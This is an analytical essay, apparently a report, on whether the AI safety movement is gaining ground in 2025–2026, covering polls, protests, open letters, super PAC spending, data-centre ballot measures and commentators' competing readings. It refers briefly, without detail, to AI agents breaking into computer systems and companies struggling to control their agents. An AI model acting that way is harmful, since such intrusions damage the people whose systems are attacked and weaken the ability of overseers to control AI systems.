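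Polls have found majorities for caution on AI since at least 2023. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reports one from a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that itself favours caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) report two more. In all three polls, people had to choose between two directions. The majority is usually smaller when people can also say that the pace is right or that they aren't sure. Polls with those options are covered in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

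| Poll | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | Slow AI down / speed it up | 72% / 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if slower / advance fast despite errors | 77% / 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach / rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% / 20% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Too quickly / about right / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
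| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowdown is good / bad / unsure or no answer | 55% / 13% / 32% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |

Most of the difference between the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos figures probably comes from the wording of the questions, so it is not good evidence that support for caution collapsed in the nine months between the polls.

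Public concern about AI may not have risen at all during 2026. Pew and AP-NORC asked similar questions, Pew before the Hugging Face break-in and AP-NORC after it, and the results were almost identical. Excluding people who told Pew they weren't sure, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is higher than the later AP-NORC figure. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question repeatedly, and the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance.

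### How much they care

David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, found that the importance voters attach to AI jumped in the week after Coxon's resignation, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many people evidently believe this without treating it as an urgent political issue.

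Five weeks later, 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). This probably doesn't contradict Shor's ranking, in which AI can rise only if another issue falls. A voter asked about AI alone can call it a major factor and might say the same of ten other issues. The exit poll question also mentioned data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Some of the gap may reflect a real increase in AI's importance to voters during the campaign, which a later edition of Shor's ranking could confirm.

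The same difference between rating and ranking appears in surveys about specific AI worries. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the same proportion for protecting workers. But when Seismic, a research group, compared the public's concerns about AI in 2025, existential risk came last in every demographic group. That survey predates the summer's incidents, and repeating it would be one of the cheapest ways to find out whether they changed people's priorities.

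### Protests

The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Pew's survey from the previous month implies that roughly 170 million American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, or about 850,000 for every marcher even on the higher estimate. A local march can't draw on the whole country, but it would be hard to find a more favourable place for one than San Francisco, which has a long tradition of protest and is home to Anthropic's office, where the march began.

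The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements try to impress the public and the authorities by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means that the participants seem to deserve a hearing, for example because they behave soberly or have clergy among them. People show unity by carrying the same banners and making the same demands. Numbers include signatures as well as crowds. Commitment is a willingness to bear costs, from marching in the rain to risking arrest. Tilly suggested thinking of a movement's strength as a product:

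strength = worthiness × unity × numbers × commitment

Nobody can calculate this product, since worthiness has no unit. The multiplication expresses the idea that great commitment can make up for a small crowd, but that a movement loses its credibility if any of the four factors falls to zero.

The AI safety movement's main weakness is its small number of participants. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. A few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India showed much more commitment in 2025 by going on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. He later organised the San Francisco march.

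The support of well-known scientists gives the movement some worthiness, but one violent person can damage it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Activists in other causes disagree about whether extreme members always harm the wider movement. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credit Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. But the blockades were not violent, so they are a poor guide to the effects of arson.

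Unity is the hardest of Tilly's measures for the movement to improve, because the easiest way to attract more people is to campaign about more subjects. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but not over extinction. Leicht expects a coalition built on such a mix of issues to lose sight of extinction altogether. If both are right, the crowds could grow tenfold without putting more pressure on companies to prevent a catastrophe.

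News reports are a poor basis for counting protests. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith's *Images of Protest* (1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington with newspaper and television coverage, and found that most demonstrations got none. Large demonstrations and those on subjects the media were already covering were much more likely to make the news. A gathering of 50 people against AI might therefore have gone unreported in 2024 but made the news in October 2026, and a count based on news reports would show growth where there was none. Reports can also misrepresent a protest, as when AI-generated coverage of the San Francisco march showed a dense crowd that never existed. An analyst would do better to record attendance at regular events held by the same groups and check organisers' claims against photographs.

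### Open letters

Signing a letter is one of the easiest ways to add to a movement's numbers, so a signature's value as evidence depends on what the signer risks by giving it. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it. Most of them risked little, because the letter asked other people to stop work. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

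Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged after six months that the letter had not stopped anything but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI developer Inflection AI, accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with developers. He had a commercial reason to dislike a pause, but he was right that a signature is weak evidence of conviction if it requires no sacrifice.

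*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees, is better evidence of conviction. The signers risked annoying their managers, and slower development could reduce the value of their shares. They also know more than most people about what the companies are building. But the risk to each signer fell as the list grew, since no company can easily fire hundreds of people. The early signatures are therefore more informative than the late ones. The letter also asked for much less than the 2023 letter did. An employee could support having the tools to slow automated AI development while hoping nobody would use them.

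The number of signatures also has to be compared with the number of people who could have signed. The 1,300 may have been a large part of the companies' research staff if most were researchers, but they were a small minority of all employees if they came from every department. Signatures also can't show how strongly anyone would resist if the company ignored the letter. Giving up shares, as a few people have done on leaving, is a much greater sacrifice than signing. Refusing to work on a particular project is riskier than signing but less of a sacrifice than giving up shares.

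### Money in the midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Most used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants one light set of national rules in place of state laws. Its main backers are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, supports candidates from both parties who want stricter rules. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

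Two other groups mainly attacked candidates. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group that wants new limits on AI and data centres, and Guardrails Alliance tries to make the AI industry's money a liability for anyone who accepts it. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, and Gage.

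| Group | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54M | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | Over $63M | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5M | All 6 opponents lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | – | All 5 general-election opponents lost |

Leading the Future has a higher success rate than Public First (85% compared with 59%) because it funded many candidates in safe seats, and a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future entered, and it lost all three. One was for the Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

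Tomorrow Together's record is also less impressive than it looks. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported in late October that the group was spending $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both lost, as did four House Republicans whom the group opposed. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election. If each of the six already had an 80% chance of losing, and the races were independent, the chance of all six losing without Tomorrow Together's spending was about 26% (0.8⁶). The true chance was higher, because a national swing moves every race in the same direction. Gage also warns about the swing, but reports the two groups' combined record as "11 for 11". This counts Husted twice, because both groups opposed him, so they had ten opponents between them.

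Public First's results are a better test because it supported Democrats and Republicans with broadly similar views on AI. Gage reports that its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Party therefore seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI, although the candidates also differed in other ways. The Democratic swing could explain every result except the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Californian Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. That one race isn't enough to show that he lost because of AI money.

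Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so a difference in party cannot explain the result. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who rose from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may have helped him, but Public First's spending may have too. The same article reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had tried to pass an AI safety bill, won his race for the state senate.

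The spending is weak evidence of public opinion. Leading the Future planned for its advertisements to discuss the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A voter persuaded by an immigration advertisement has expressed no opinion on AI regulation. Both sides also depend on a few rich donors. Gage reports that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave Leading the Future $75 million, and that Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $40 million. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, this money shows that each side has a few very generous constituents, but not how many adherents it has.

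Spending totals differ by source. Gage uses election filings to count $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, including $27.9 million on the industry's side. The figures for Leading the Future and Public First in the table add up to at least $117 million, perhaps because they include advertising by non-profit groups that doesn't appear in those filings. By both totals, the groups that want stricter rules spent more than their opponents.

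The industry's campaign lost strength. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman also backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Donors may have decided that the public had turned against them. They may also have seen no need to give, since the group finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, cites The Intercept's finding that the two largest networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, so the November results are a weak test of how much their money can influence elections.

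### Votes on data centres

In November, voters approved 44 local measures to restrict data centres and the industry won only one, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 measures. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of elections, counted 46 losses for the industry among the 47 measures decided over the whole year. In all three counts, the industry's only win was in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota.

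These votes are strong evidence that people in those towns dislike data centres, but almost no evidence about whether they fear catastrophic AI. Many of the measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or delay approvals, for example by 180 days. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organiser in Florida who heard about utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door. Residents also worried about pollution, water, noise and having no say over what was built near them. Many of these objections could also apply to a warehouse or a power station.

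The towns aren't a random sample. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, which people usually organise where a project already faces opposition. Nearly half of the successful measures were in Ohio, which already had more than 250 data centres. A national vote would probably have been closer, although six in ten adults told Pew they wouldn't be comfortable with a new data centre in their area.

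Some voters may have hoped that fewer data centres would slow the development of dangerous models, while others wanted cheaper electricity, and vote totals don't show how many were in each group. Exit pollsters could find out by asking voters for their main reason in their own words, before mentioning AI or electricity prices. An analyst could also compare the results with votes on other large industrial projects, such as warehouses, in similar towns. If data centres did no worse than warehouses, fear of AI would explain little of the result.

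### Whether attention will last

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in which public attention rises and falls even when the problem stays much the same. In the first stage, the problem alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, they become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about the problem, so interest gradually declines and another issue takes its place. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though usually more than it did at the start, and the agencies and laws created in the second stage often survive.

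The United States in autumn 2026 appears to be in the second stage, with some signs of the third. The CBS poll found people who wanted AI to slow down but also wanted to beat China, and they have not yet had to choose. Politicians may force them to choose once a bill would delay products that people use or reduce the value of their pensions.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through the whole cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from the arrangements that caused it, and if it wasn't exciting enough to stay in the news. Catastrophic risk from AI meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how often AI agents break into computer systems. Data centres are different, because people with high electricity bills get them every month, whether or not AI is in the news. Attention to data centres and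 jobs could therefore last while attention to catastrophe fades, and a poll about "AI" in general would miss the change. The theory also has a serious weakness as a forecast, because it doesn't say how long any stage lasts, so almost any rise and fall will fit it afterwards.

How long attention lasts may depend on what caused it. Understanding AI points out that Coxon's warning followed a summer of news about companies struggling to control their agents. If incidents caused most of the surge, attention should fall during a quiet few months and return with the next break-in, whatever campaigners do. If campaigning caused most of it, attention should be higher where campaigners are active and rise and fall with their budgets. It may be impossible to say what percentage each contributed, because incidents give campaigners something to point to and campaigners tell people what the incidents mean.

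Comparing places would still help. People in Britain and Canada could also read about the Hugging Face break-in, but they didn't see the American election advertisements. If AI became more important to people there by as much as it did in the United States, incidents and news coverage are more likely causes than the advertisements. Within the United States, researchers could compare neighbouring television markets where Tomorrow Together did and did not advertise. Better still, a group could choose at random which areas get its next campaign and poll people in all of them before and after.

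A pollster would need to ask the same question for at least a year to show that attention has lasted, ideally an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. Shor told Democrats in November that they were watching "the birth of a new political issue". If he is right, AI should still rank higher in late 2027 than it did in August 2026, even in months without a major incident. PauseAI and similar groups could also help show whether attention lasts by publishing how many people attend a second event and how many give small amounts every month.

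## How commentators have read the same events

People who disagree about whether AI safety is gaining or losing ground usually accept the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. Nobody disputes that the 2023 call for a pause failed, that the Paris summit dropped "safety" from its title, or that Coxon's resignation brought AI risk to a mass audience. Commentators have had this argument about what such events mean at least four times since 2023.

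### The pause letter and Cowen's obituary

No leading developer stopped work after the March 2023 letter. Six months later, Axios judged that its organisers had failed to bring about a halt but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Since the letter, voters had repeatedly told pollsters they were worried, the White House had obtained safety promises from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China had hurried to finish their rules.

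Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter as executive director of the Future of Life Institute, was more selective. He dismissed the White House promises as far too weak, but had hopes for Britain's coming summit and for American legislation in 2024, which never passed. He also thought China's approval process for chatbot models proved that governments can delay a release. Axios noticed that he now spoke of "slowing down" AI rather than pausing it for six months. Lowering his target after the pause failed may have been sensible, but it also made progress easier to report.

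Axios's reading is weakest on cause and effect. ChatGPT came out four months before the letter, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so much of the concern and some of the regulation would have come without the letter.

Cowen concluded from the same failed letter that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. He added that they would also remember it as the time when the work of making AI safer began in earnest. The Irish Times published his column in full as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024).

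Cowen's evidence on legislative priorities was a guidance document from a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. It proposed federal support for AI research and stressed America's lead over China. Cowen inferred that lawmakers would rather accept the risks of American AI than face Chinese AI with nothing to counter it. But he also called the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states the biggest obstacle to AI development. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the safety movement was dead, although many of those bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. This part of his argument depended on a forecast that Congress would replace the state bills with lighter national rules, which it had not done by December 2026.

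Other politicians moved in the opposite direction that same week. In *The AI safety movement is waning*, a Semafor digest, Capelouto (2024) reported that EU ministers had just approved the AI Act and that 16 companies had made new safety commitments in Seoul. Capelouto also relayed a Fast Company journalist's view that the push for a global agreement was faltering, because far fewer people attended the Seoul summit than the one in Britain. An observer could therefore cite the Seoul summit as evidence of either progress or decline.

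Cowen also argued that markets would not be reaching new highs if the end of the world were near. But an investor can fear AI and still buy shares. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 without AI, $200 if AI goes well and nothing if it kills everyone. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should still value them at $180, more than they would be worth without AI. She also gains nothing by betting on extinction, because she would not be alive to collect.

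Mowshowitz made the point about betting in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (September 2026), where he also disputed another inference Cowen had drawn from prices. Cowen thought shares in cybersecurity firms should fall after the Hugging Face break-in, but Mowshowitz expected demand for their services to rise. He recalled that Nvidia's shares had fallen when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, in his view, showed how useful Nvidia's chips were. Interest rates would test Cowen's argument better than share prices, since people who expected to die soon would have little reason to save.

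Cowen wrote that top scientists were not publishing models in Science or Nature that predicted catastrophe. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had published a model in which AI raised world output only modestly, and Bostrom's new book was more optimistic than his earlier work. Capelouto's digest mentions a recent letter in Science in which AI researchers called for concrete commitments. This only partly answers Cowen, because a letter shows concern but is not the kind of model he was asking for. Acemoglu's forecast is weak evidence too, since someone can expect AI to do little for growth and still worry about its misuse.

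Cowen mentioned the closure of one institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, and said the reasons were unknown. The institute attributed its closure to a dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Two years later, *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, observed that most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still existed and that many had expanded. Cowen could not have known that when he wrote, but it suggests that one closure was a poor guide to the field's momentum.

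Share prices and academic papers are relevant to whether AI is dangerous, but much less so to whether the movement had died, because a movement can be mistaken and still grow. The Senate document and the spring's product launches are better evidence for Cowen's claim, since they show that the movement was not getting what it had asked for.

Cowen was optimistic about safety because of history. Nobody had solved the dangers of the printing press or the computer in advance; people dealt with problems case by case, and he wanted AI companies to release systems and improve them in the same way. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in Time when the pause letter came out. He wrote that if AI had to meet the engineering standards of an ordinary bridge, the whole field would have to shut down at once. The main question between them is whether people could recover from an early failure, because trial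 and error works when the first failures are small, but not if the first serious one is irreversible.

In June 2024, Desmond compared the two men's views in *Is the AI Safety Movement, Said to be Dead, Coming Back?* and thought the movement might already be reviving. Nine current and former OpenAI employees had just accused the company of a culture of recklessness and published a letter asking companies to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously. One of the organisers, Kokotajlo, had put $1.7 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A comparison of signature counts would show a fall from over 1,000 to nine, but would not reflect these nine people's inside knowledge of the company.

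Cowen added on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he had drafted the column before the turmoil at OpenAI and that his argument did not depend on it. People who cite the closure of the Superalignment team as proof that he was right are therefore making a different argument from his.

### Leicht and the limits of expert advice

By early 2025 the new American administration was openly hostile to AI safety, and Vice President Vance had rejected "safety" as the theme of the AI summits. Leicht concluded in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that this was more than a temporary setback, because the movement's main method had stopped working.

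Safety advocates' method was to be the first to explain AI to powerful people. In 2023 few politicians understood the technology and most admitted that they didn't, so they welcomed briefings from leading experts, who could also warn them about the risks. Leicht's best example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, whose meetings with safety advocates led to the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit.

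Leicht gave two reasons why this could not be repeated. Politicians now knew more about AI, and many thought they knew more than they did, so they no longer wanted neutral information. They had also stopped seeing the experts as neutral. An aide could find out in one search which side an adviser had taken on California's SB 1047, and Republicans associated AI safety with President Biden. One reader compared this with the 1950s, when scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban lost authority because equally qualified scientists contradicted them.

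Without that method, Leicht thought the movement needed some other way to make politicians care, and he found three that it lacked:

- Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank them as a priority, while opponents could appeal to jobs and American power.
- Neither party had adopted the cause. Republicans saw it as Democratic enough to attack, but Democrats didn't care enough to pass it when they won.
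- Congress sometimes passes cheap, obscure measures with votes from both parties. Leicht thought AI safety was too costly politically to pass this way.

He also warned against renaming the cause "AI security", which he thought would fool nobody if the policies stayed the same. And he warned against backing any state bill or anti-technology coalition that offered a quick win, because the movement would then be answerable for every unpopular rule that came with it.

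More hopeful commentators pointed to what had lasted. Jess Whittlestone argued in Transformer in November 2025 that advocates could keep safety policy on the agenda even when governments did not prioritise it. Most of the institutes created after Bletchley had survived, which supports her argument, though this is a modest achievement for people who had hoped for binding international rules.

A more direct challenge came from the campaign group ControlAI. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reported that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. ControlAI sent politicians cold emails and talked openly about extinction, although some people had advised it to stick to current issues. If the figures are right, briefings still worked in Britain.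 However, even if all 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, they would make up only about one in six of its members, and supporting a campaign commits a politician to very little.

Other critics accepted Leicht's diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion, that if private persuasion had failed, the movement should appeal to the public. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades, turned to it with a book, a tour and speeches. Leicht thought a popular movement might ruin the field's best assets, which were the credibility of its experts and the vague goodwill of most voters.

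In his essay, he saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, and some did after the Hugging Face break-in. But he had also written that a serious accident could change the politics, and that waiting for one would be a poor strategy because the first might be catastrophic.

### "Have we already lost?"

In the LessWrong series of April 2026, a writer who had helped write the original proposal for companies' safety policies said in the second paragraph of each post that the AI safety community was not "losing", though people could easily mistake the series' title for an admission of defeat. The writer defined losing as passing a point after which catastrophe becomes likely and the community can no longer prevent it. One reader thought this was a bad definition because people outside the community might still be able to prevent it.

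The opening post of *Have we already lost?* sets out the plan as the author understood it in 2024. Companies would promise to halt development if tests found dangerous capabilities, which would provide more time. Researchers would then use powerful but still controllable AI systems to do much of the remaining safety research. Finally, people would turn the results into technical and political solutions, though the author admits nobody had worked this part out in much detail.

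The next post, also titled *Have we already lost?*, lists what went wrong. Anthropic had weakened its promises, and other companies' policies had never been as strict. AI was improving fast enough that the author could not rule out almost fully automated programming by 2028. The most ambitious research, including attempts to understand models completely, had mostly not paid off. The American government opposed "AI safety" by name. So much of the field's talent had gone to Anthropic that, in the author's view, the field barely existed independently of the company.

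Readers disputed the last point most. One called it an exaggeration because many safety organisations are not part of Anthropic. Another thought it false for governance and public opinion but plausible for technical work, because many worrying behaviours appear only in the largest models, which outsiders cannot study freely. The author also claimed that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, but gave no figures. McAleese's count for 2025 had about 40 of 600 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. On those figures, Anthropic's researchers would need, on average, 14 times the weight of researchers elsewhere to make up half the weighted total. The claim is only plausible if McAleese missed a large part of Anthropic's team, or if the author was including people outside that team.

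In the series, the author counts some facts as both bad news and good. Anthropic's success drew talent away from independent groups, but it also meant that a company the author trusted more than its rivals could compete for the lead. Rapid progress left less time for research, but it made the danger concrete. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do to insecure software, advocates no longer had to rely on hypothetical examples. Before the summer's break-ins, the author also thought that everyday methods for controlling models had worked for longer than some people expected.

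Another reader objected that this had been the plan of one group, the people around the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, and that others had worked to keep different plans going. This is a strong objection to judging the field by the series, because an ambitious programme can fail while the rest of the field carries on.

Outsiders were also divided that spring. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and planning children's birthday parties. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* announced that AI safety had entered the political mainstream, citing new interest in Washington and talks between American and Chinese leaders in Beijing. The accounts are two months apart and describe different groups, so interest could have grown among officials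 even as most families stopped discussing the subject.

Advocates of a broader movement thought this was the problem. In Transformer's report on the movement that spring, John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, described AI safety as a set of islands that needed an ocean to connect them. He wanted campaigners to approach parents, workers and people living near data centres, and to make unsafe AI bad for business. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video makers to talk about AI risk, complained that people in the field rarely try anything without proof that it will work, though such proof is impossible for a kind of campaign that nobody has run.

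Sherman's career illustrates the risk that worried Leicht. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper response to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. The episode shows how quickly a speaker with a popular style can damage a cautious organisation, though one badly chosen spokesman doesn't show that public campaigning is a mistake.

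### Preference cascades and the elections

Mowshowitz wrote in September 2026 that a preference cascade had already begun before Coxon resigned, with people finally admitting they thought AI might kill everyone. He wrote that Coxon then turned it into "an avalanche". He no longer thought a ban on superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar proposed that week, was certain to fail.

The idea comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it to explain why revolutions such as those of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprise almost everyone. People often hide their opinions when voicing them might lose them friends or a job. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they feel safe doing the same.

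Suppose ten engineers are all privately worried about AI. One will speak regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine. Only one person speaks, because nobody else's threshold has been reached. Now suppose one of the engineers who needed two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, which makes two speakers and prompts the other engineer who needed two. Each new speaker then prompts the next until all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

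If Mowshowitz is right, the earlier silence was poor evidence that people in AI companies were calm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many similar ones had not. Mowshowitz's theory suggests a possible answer, that the message was the same but the audience's thresholds had fallen. Senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon within days, and more than 1,300 employees had signed a letter in July about slowing AI, so many of them were clearly worried before he spoke.

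Other people seem to have changed their minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer had read about the risks for years but felt deep down that extinction was implausible in the near future, until the Hugging Face break-in. The members of Congress who asked Soares how much time was left were probably learning about the subject rather than admitting a fear they already had. A third possibility is that people may be catching a fear from one another that few of them had before. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill titled his response to Coxon "The contagion of fear", as Willison noted on his weblog.

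Anonymous surveys of staff could have helped distinguish these explanations. In a cascade, they would have found many worried staff before September and about as many afterwards. If people learned from the break-in or caught the fear from colleagues, the number would have risen. National polls found almost the same level of concern in February and September, which fits a cascade, but most of the public had never had to hide their opinion of AI from an employer. Without surveys of staff, a cascade is only a plausible explanation for part of what happened.

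Understanding AI looked at the same surge of attention and concluded that nobody would force AI companies to change their business in the next few months. The House had just begun a seven-week recess, and China and the United States did not seem close to a deal. It also reported that some company leaders were willing to slow down voluntarily, especially if their rivals did too. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, wanted a global treaty to pause frontier AI and was urging supporters to drop everything because their moment had come. Both could be right, since a campaign's best opportunity may come long before any law passes, and Congress had still not passed one by December.

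The November elections also produced competing claims. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described the Democratic victory as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Brad Carson of Public First spoke of a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, according to NDTV Profit.

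The rival reading is that voters were judging President Trump and the economy. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Miller and colleagues also mention strong national headwinds. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. A group that small could decide only very close races. Gallup found that AI ranked tenth of eleven issues. But an issue can influence people who don't put it first, and 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

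The Cato Institute adds that those voters were more likely to choose Democrats. It is unclear whether concern about AI led people to vote Democratic or whether they adopted the concern because their party's candidates talked about it. Even the winners' views are uncertain. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed the kind of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

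Investors, whose calm Cowen had cited in 2024, reacted this time. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell about 9% the next day, while Nvidia's fell 1.5%. Investors were probably pricing in limits on data centres rather than catastrophe from AI. According to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026), Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank expected two years of confrontation, oversight and gridlock, with most existing policies still in place. According to Transformer, strict liability for developers might now be possible. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, responded by backing a national moratorium on data centres, so Democrats are no longer the only source of pressure.

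### Why the readings differ

| Commentator | Compared with | Main evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, September 2023 | Before the pause letter | Polls, company promises, a summit | Battle lost, but perhaps winning a longer fight |
| Cowen, May 2024 | The pause letter | Senate priorities, markets, launches | Movement dead, safety work beginning |
| Leicht, early 2025 | The successes of 2023 | Hostile governments, no party support | Old approach finished |
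| *Have we already lost?*, April 2026 | The plan of 2024 | Weaker promises, concentrated talent | Serious setbacks, not lost |
| Mowshowitz, September 2026 | The previous few weeks | Resignations and public admissions | An avalanche |
| Understanding AI, September 2026 | Existing law | Congress's calendar, US–China talks | Nobody will force companies to change soon |

Whether a commentator finds growth or decline depends largely on the starting date. If a movement grows from 10 groups to 100 and then falls to 60, it has grown sixfold since the beginning and shrunk by 40% since its peak. Cowen compared May 2024 with the month he considered the peak, so he could only have found a decline. Axios compared September 2023 with a time when few politicians had thought about the subject. Neither choice is wrong, but a writer who calls a movement "waning" should state the starting date.

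Some commentators also judge the movement when their readers care about the field, or the reverse. Cowen's obituary covered only the movement, but someone who remembers only the headline will think he predicted the end of the field too. The LessWrong author described a "community" made up largely of researchers, and might have judged PauseAI or the politicians who took up the issue differently.

Mowshowitz and Understanding AI differed mainly because one wrote about attention and the other about law. Carson and Leading the Future's spokesman differed in the same way. Attention may matter a great deal even before any law passes. In the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, predicted that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

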